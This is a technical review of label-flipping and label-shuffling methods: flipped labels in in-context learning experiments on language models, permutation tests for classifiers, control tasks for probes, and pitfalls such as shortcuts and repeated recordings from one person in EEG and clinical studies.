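*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tests whether smaller open models can follow flipped labels, using eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, eight data sets and prompts with up to eight examples. It treats each model as two classifiers. The first, $f_0$, receives an instruction but no examples, so its predictions reflect the model's prior knowledge. The second, $f_k$, receives the same instruction and $k$ examples.

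Let $c(x)$ be the usual correct label and $\varphi(c(x))$ the flipped one. The study uses three main measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = P\left(f_k(x) = c(x)\right)$$

$$\text{prior alignment} = P\left(f_k(x) = f_0(x)\right)$$

$$\text{prompt alignment} = P\left(f_k(x) = \varphi(c(x))\right)$$

Eight correct examples in the prompt raised the average accuracy of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 69.5% to 79.3%. On film-review sentences, 89.8% of its predictions were the same as without examples. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine what a model already knows instead of replacing it. This conclusion fits the film-review results better than those for recognising duplicate questions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4% and only 34.9% of predictions stayed the same.

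With flipped labels, the headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. The study defines this rate as

$$P\left(f_k(x) = c(x) \text{ and } f_k(x) = \varphi(c(x))\right)$$

A single prediction cannot equal two different labels, so this rate is zero for any model, even one that follows the flipped labels perfectly. A rate of zero is therefore not evidence that models cannot follow flipped labels. Prompt alignment measures whether they do, and in a two-label task it equals 100% minus accuracy.

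The accuracy figures contradict the claim that the models cannot be moved. The table gives results for film-review sentences.

| Model | Correct labels, 8 examples | Flipped, 1 | Flipped, 2 | Flipped, 4 | Flipped, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
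| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

With eight flipped examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time. Its accuracy dropped by 29 points between four and eight examples, so it might well have fallen further with the 32 that Wei, Wei and colleagues used. The flipped examples hardly affected the smaller Gemma model. These results suggest that models partly follow flipped labels, to a degree that varies between models, rather than reaching a fixed limit.

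However, accuracy below 50% does not always show that a model is following the flipped labels. On a hate speech dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.4% with eight flipped examples, but it scored only 41.3% with no examples. The low score could mean that the model reverted to the poor predictions it made without examples.

Tasks with more than two labels can help distinguish a model that follows the flipped labels from one that is confused by them. For news topics, Krishna Kumar shifted each of the four labels by one place, so that "world" became "sports" and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama model gave the usual label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%. The remaining 35% of its answers matched neither, so the altered examples disrupted the classifier more often than they taught it the new rule.

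### State-space and hybrid models

Most current language models are transformers, which can use every earlier token directly when processing a new one. A state-space model instead compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, which it updates with each new token. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with around 1 billion parameters.

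In one experiment, Wang, Tse and Zhu varied the share of correct labels in the examples and scored answers against the usual labels. On 16 data sets that required understanding a text, such as sentiment analysis, every model's performance depended on that share. They say this contradicts Min and colleagues. Adding more examples helped only when most of the labels were correct, and lowered performance when a quarter or fewer were.

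In another experiment, Wang, Tse and Zhu consistently replaced each correct answer with a particular wrong one, in both the examples and the test items. All seven models scored higher with these examples than without any, and the researchers conclude that all of them can learn the new pairing. Mamba2, a state-space model, and Zamba2, a hybrid, gained from the flipped examples even though they had gained almost nothing from correctly labelled ones.

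A model can make such a gain without learning much. If it is right 70% of the time on a two-label task without examples, it will match the flipped labels only 30% of the time. Examples that only made it answer at random would raise that to 50%. The gain therefore shows that flipped examples affect small models of all three types, but only a score clearly above chance would show that a model had learned the new rule.

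### Results from 2026

Current large models can follow altered labels closely when the prompt contains many examples. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) tested models on peptides, short chains of amino acids that chemists write as strings of letters. Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B) and two models built to choose from a fixed list of labels predicted properties such as whether a peptide assembles itself into larger structures. Each prompt contained 120 to 328 labelled peptides.

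The mean macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels) was about 0.63 with correct labels, 0.41 with no examples and 0.20 with altered labels. Scores were lower with altered labels than with no examples in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task. On the three tasks with two labels, guessing would give nearly 0.5, so scores this low mean the models were largely applying the flipped rule. On the two tasks with three labels, a low score could also come from confusion.

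The models had much less prior knowledge of peptides than of film reviews, so it was relatively easy to override in these tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing a data set published after the models' training with older ones. They report that altered labels reduced performance more on the new data, which might mean that the models had partly memorised the older data. But the largest drop, 0.693 for GPT-6.1 Sol, was on an older data set. The drops on the cancer data may have been smaller because the models performed poorly there even with correct labels.

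Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences on a prediction separately. They gave language models prompts with 12 examples, once with ordinary label words such as "animal" and "food" and once with those words exchanged. For each prompt, they calculated the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels, the examples and the word meanings favour the same answer. With exchanged labels, they favour opposite answers. This gives

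$$R = \frac{m_{\text{ordinary}} + m_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_{\text{ordinary}} - m_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}$$

where $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the meanings of the words. The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Margin, ordinary | Margin, exchanged | $R$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
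| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the labels are exchanged, the smallest model assigns the two labels about equal probability because the examples and the word meanings influence it about equally in opposite directions. Equal probabilities therefore don't show that the model failed to learn from the examples. Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster, and the largest model assigns the label that fits the examples nearly three times the probability of the other. The answer can therefore seem to flip suddenly as models get larger, even though the underlying change is gradual.

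Gao and Gao also tested an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model. Both influences were about 2.5 times as strong as in the base model, and their ratio was almost the same. Instruction tuning therefore does not always shift the balance from examples towards word meanings, although it appeared to do so in Flan-PaLM.

### Ignoring the labels or reading them as errors

A person asked to sort reviews by sentiment, and given eight examples that all have the wrong label, might reasonably decide that the labels were a mistake and sort the new reviews in the normal way. Krishna Kumar's prompts encourage this interpretation because they keep the instruction to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative. A model that gives the usual answer is therefore still following the instruction, even though it disregards the examples.

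The earlier calculation can include this possibility. If the labels are random errors, each flipped label has a probability of 50%, compared with 90% if someone swapped them deliberately. Each flipped example therefore multiplies the odds of a deliberate swap over random error by 1.8. After eight examples the factor is about 110, and after 32 it is about 150 million. If random errors seemed a thousand times more likely at the start, they would still be more likely after eight examples but not after 32.

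If this account is right, models should keep getting better at following flipped labels as the number of examples grows. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models followed flipped labels significantly more often than chance, but then stopped improving, and remained less certain than with ordinary labels even when the prompt was as long as the model allowed. With that many examples, the flipped labels should no longer look like errors, so the usual meanings of the label words seem to have a separate, lasting influence.

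Meaningless label words help to explain why a model does not follow flipped labels. If the examples consistently pair positive reviews with "foo", the label has no usual meaning to override and does not look like a mistake. A model that still does not follow the examples probably cannot learn the pairing. If a model follows these examples but not ones with flipped labels, it can learn a pairing, so something about the familiar words must be interfering. Wei, Wei and colleagues found this pattern in text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model, which followed the examples up to 74 percentage points more often with meaningless labels than with flipped ones.

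However, a test with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" may underestimate how much a model learns from examples with ordinary labels. For the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, Gao and Gao measured a margin of 1.62 with invented labels, compared with the 2.87 they attribute to the examples when the labels are real words.

Models also tend to answer only with words they have seen as labels. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) gave models descriptions of dogs and cats with nonsense words as labels, assigned without any rule. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog" when it was the right answer. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were split equally between the two labels. Random labels may do little harm partly because both label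 words usually still appear in the prompt.

A model may fail to follow flipped labels because the usual meanings of the label words influence its answers, or because it treats the flipped labels as errors. Using meaningless labels removes both possible causes, so it cannot show which one was responsible. A researcher could test this by keeping the flipped labels and stating in the instruction that the swap is deliberate. If the model then follows the examples, it was able to apply the new rule all along, and its earlier answers probably reflected how it had interpreted the task.

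## Shuffling the labels a classifier is trained on

Shuffling the training labels requires training a new model, unlike flipping the labels in a prompt, which tests a model that is already trained. Shuffling removes any real link between the sequences and their labels, so the new model can score well on held-out data only by luck, by favouring the most common label or through a flaw in the evaluation.

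### The permutation test

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, study a test that repeats this many times. The researcher trains a classifier on the real labels and records its held-out score, then shuffles the labels, retrains from scratch and records the new score. After $m$ shuffles, $b$ of which matched or beat the real score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

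If 4 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real one, $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$.

The null hypothesis is that inputs and labels are independent, so every assignment of the same labels to the given inputs was equally likely. If it is true, the real run is one of 1,000 runs that differ only by chance, and its chance of ranking among the best five is at most 5 in 1,000. A small p-value is therefore evidence that a link exists and that the classifier learned some of it. A large p-value may mean that there is no link, that the classifier did not learn it or that there were too few data.

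The formula adds 1 to each count to include the real run, which limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles per comparison, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. *Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) retrained nine EEG classifiers with a single shuffle each. Their average accuracy was 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A single shuffle is a useful check for leaks in the evaluation, but it cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

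Shuffling also provides a better baseline than assuming that a guessing classifier would choose every label equally often. In *CIPHER* (2026), a classifier used EEG to identify a speech sound's manner of articulation (how the sound is produced). It was right 64.9% of the time, but classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 66.5%, presumably because some categories were more common than others. The p-value was 0.706.

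### Shuffling features within a class

Ojala and Garriga also describe a test of whether a classifier uses dependence between features. The researcher shuffles the values of each feature separately among examples with the same label, rather than shuffling the labels. Each feature on its own still predicts the label as well as before, but any dependence between features within a class disappears. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent within each class.

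Suppose that positive reviews contain "good" or "not bad", negative reviews contain "bad" or "not good", and all four phrases are equally common. Neither "not" nor "good" predicts the label alone, but knowing whether each is present determines it. After the shuffle, all four phrases are equally common in both classes, so no classifier can do better than chance. If no review contained "not", the shuffle would make no difference.

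The researcher retrains on each shuffled data set and calculates the p-value as before. A small p-value is evidence that the classifier benefits from the dependence between features. The test suits features with a fixed meaning, such as whether a word occurs in a text. Swapping the third word of one review with the third word of another would produce nonsense, which would partly account for the result.

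### Why training accuracy is not enough

A classifier can score perfectly on its training data even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the training pictures in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. The table compares two of these networks with the same networks trained on the real labels.

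| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | Real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

All four networks had the same training accuracy, but their test accuracy ranged from 86% down to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. These networks could memorise individual pictures, so high training accuracy did not show that the pictures and labels were related. The permutation test therefore has to use held-out scores. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the ongoing debate about why networks that can memorise noise still do well on new natural data.

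### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states. Researchers train probes to find out what information those states contain, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. But a probe can succeed without detecting grammar. If the states identify the word as "walk", the probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise in this way. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. They define selectivity as

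$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The probes were trained to predict one of 45 grammatical tags from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | States from | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
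| Network with 1,000 hidden units | First layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | First layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on the arbitrary ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units made the arbitrary tags harder to memorise and barely lowered accuracy on the real ones.

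Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first and barely more accurate than those on an untrained layer. But they were also worse at memorising words, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that they relied more on grammatical information and less on word identity.

Critics have questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success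 on random tags comes only from the probe, not from the states it reads.

Some recent work uses "selectivity" for a different comparison. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) trained a probe to identify the nationality of the persona a model was writing as. Accuracy was 96.8% with real labels and 49.9% with shuffled ones, and the paper calls the 46.9-point difference selectivity. Shuffling labels example by example leaves no rule that carries over to held-out data, so even a probe that memorises well will score near chance. The difference then measures how far the real score is above chance, not how easily the probe can memorise words.

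### A shortcut passes the test

Shuffling labels breaks their link with every part of the input. In the film-review example, it would separate the labels from both the reviewers' opinions and the actors' names. A classifier that relied entirely on the names and one that relied on the opinions would both do well when trained on real labels and fall to chance when trained on shuffled ones.

For example, in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) trained a decoder to tell whether people were imagining a spoken prompt or resting, based on their EEG, and tested it on people left out of training. Accuracy was 61.0% with real labels and averaged 50.0% with shuffled ones. None of the 200 shuffled runs reached 61.0%, so the p-value was 0.005.

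However, people always rested before the prompt and imagined speaking after it. Adeika and Osuagwu applied the same decoder to the two seconds before people began imagining, when they took in the prompt and prepared to say it.

| Interval | Share labelled "imagery" |
|---|---|
| Rest | 39.4% |
| After the prompt began, before imagery | 66.3% |
| Imagery | 61.4% |

A decoder that detected imagery should have labelled the middle interval as rest, but this one labelled it "imagery" slightly more often than it did actual imagery. Adeika and Osuagwu conclude that it detected a change of state after the prompt. The permutation test correctly showed that the recordings and labels were linked, but it could not identify the link.

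Researchers sometimes conclude more from shuffling labels than the test supports. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model's answer to a medical question is correct. Their AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probes detect correctness rather than "spurious structure". But if the model got long questions wrong more often, a probe that detected only length would also beat chance with real labels and not with shuffled ones.

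Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, found that probes on five EEG models could tell which of two data sets a recording came from with an AUC of 1.000. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the labels. If one data set contained most of the patients with a disease, a diagnostic probe could rely on the source of the recording, an unwanted cue, and still pass the label-shuffling test.

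Shuffling labels only within groups can rule out a particular shortcut as the full explanation for a classifier's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. For the control probes, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. The real probes still had a higher AUC, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position could not explain their whole score. The same reasoning applies to shuffling brain recordings only within one person, session and task.

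A researcher can also train a classifier on the suspected cue alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier whose only input is short strings of characters from the text. The classifier measures how well surface wording predicts the label without the language model's internal states. Like the limited shuffle, this approach tests only a cue the researcher has thought of.

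### Several recordings of one person

A permutation test assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015, *Multi-level block permutation*). Shuffling labels among individual recordings breaks this assumption when several recordings come from one person, because they resemble each other and, in a study of a lasting disease, share a diagnosis. Giving half of them a different diagnosis creates data that could never have arisen, even if the disease had no effect on the recordings.

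Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, show what can go wrong. They used voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings from each person. As in many studies, they split the recordings at random, so everyone's voice was in both the training and the test data. They then shuffled the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new diagnosis.

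When the researchers shuffled diagnoses between speakers, the AUCs centred on 0.95, because the classifier could identify each voice and output the diagnosis assigned to it, real or not. The AUC with real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so there was little evidence that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. If the researchers had shuffled the labels of individual recordings instead, the shuffled AUCs would have been close to 0.5, and the real result would have looked like overwhelming evidence.

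Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend keeping all of a person's recordings on the same side of the train/test split. This prevents the classifier from recognizing a voice from training and predicting the diagnosis that went with it, but the number of independent cases is still the number of people. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies in which 20 to 80 people each contributed 8 to 30 stretches of data with no real link to the label. Each person's data stayed on one side of the split. A statistical test that treated every stretch as independent still found a significant effect in 70% to 80% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. Shuffling labels between people, with each person's stretches kept together, reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 10%.

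The same principle applies to probes that label every token in a sequence, since neighbouring labels may depend on each other. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another. On a nested-bracket task, real probes reached 100% accuracy, while control probes stayed at about 24%, the accuracy possible from position alone.

If the label changes within a person, as with rest and imagery, researchers usually shuffle it within that person. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026) explains that shuffling across people would also destroy the differences between them, which could raise the shuffled scores for reasons unrelated to the label. But shuffling within a person assumes that the order of the recordings does not matter, and EEG drifts over time. Adeika and Osuagwu attribute roughly a quarter of their decoder's margin above chance to elapsed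 time and drift. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026) shuffled the order of EEG segments within each person, so it treats its results as descriptive and does not use them to declare significance.

Shuffling within a person can also push scores below chance. Suppose a person has ten recordings of each of two classes, and a researcher tests on one recording at a time. Whenever the test recording belongs to class A, the training data contain nine As and ten Bs. A classifier that has learned only to favour the more common class will then always be wrong. In 40 two-class comparisons within people, Adeika and Osuagwu found an average accuracy of 49.1% with shuffled labels, and they consider their within-person p-values too small.

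A shuffled average below 50% is not a problem if the original labels would show the same bias if they were unrelated to the sequences. But the p-value becomes too small if the original labels were balanced between training and test data and shuffling upset that balance. Alve avoids this by splitting the data again after each shuffle, using the new labels.

### Repeating every choice that used the labels

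Researchers often try several classifiers and report the best one. If they choose it before shuffling the labels, only the real score benefits from the search, because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a typical one. In Alve's simulations with eight candidates and no real effect, this produced a significant result 24% of the time. Repeating the whole search for every shuffle reduced the rate to 4%. Both rates are imprecise because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulations.

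The same issue arises with probes because researchers usually train one for every layer of a model. In the medical study, the shuffled AUC of 0.488 is an average over all layers. The shuffled AUC for the best layer averaged about 0.56 across models and writing styles and reached 0.622 in one case. If the scores of 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels also came from the best layers, they should be compared with these higher shuffled scores. The gap is then smaller than in the paper's comparison, but still substantial.

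Alve repeated the full search in two real studies of depression. For 55 people wearing wrist activity monitors, the AUC was 0.928 and the p-value was 0.005. For 38 students tracked by smartphone, only seven of whom had depression scores above the cut-off, the AUC was 0.636 and the p-value was 0.17. The student data included 1,938 week-long stretches, more than twice as many as the wrist-monitor data, but came from fewer people.
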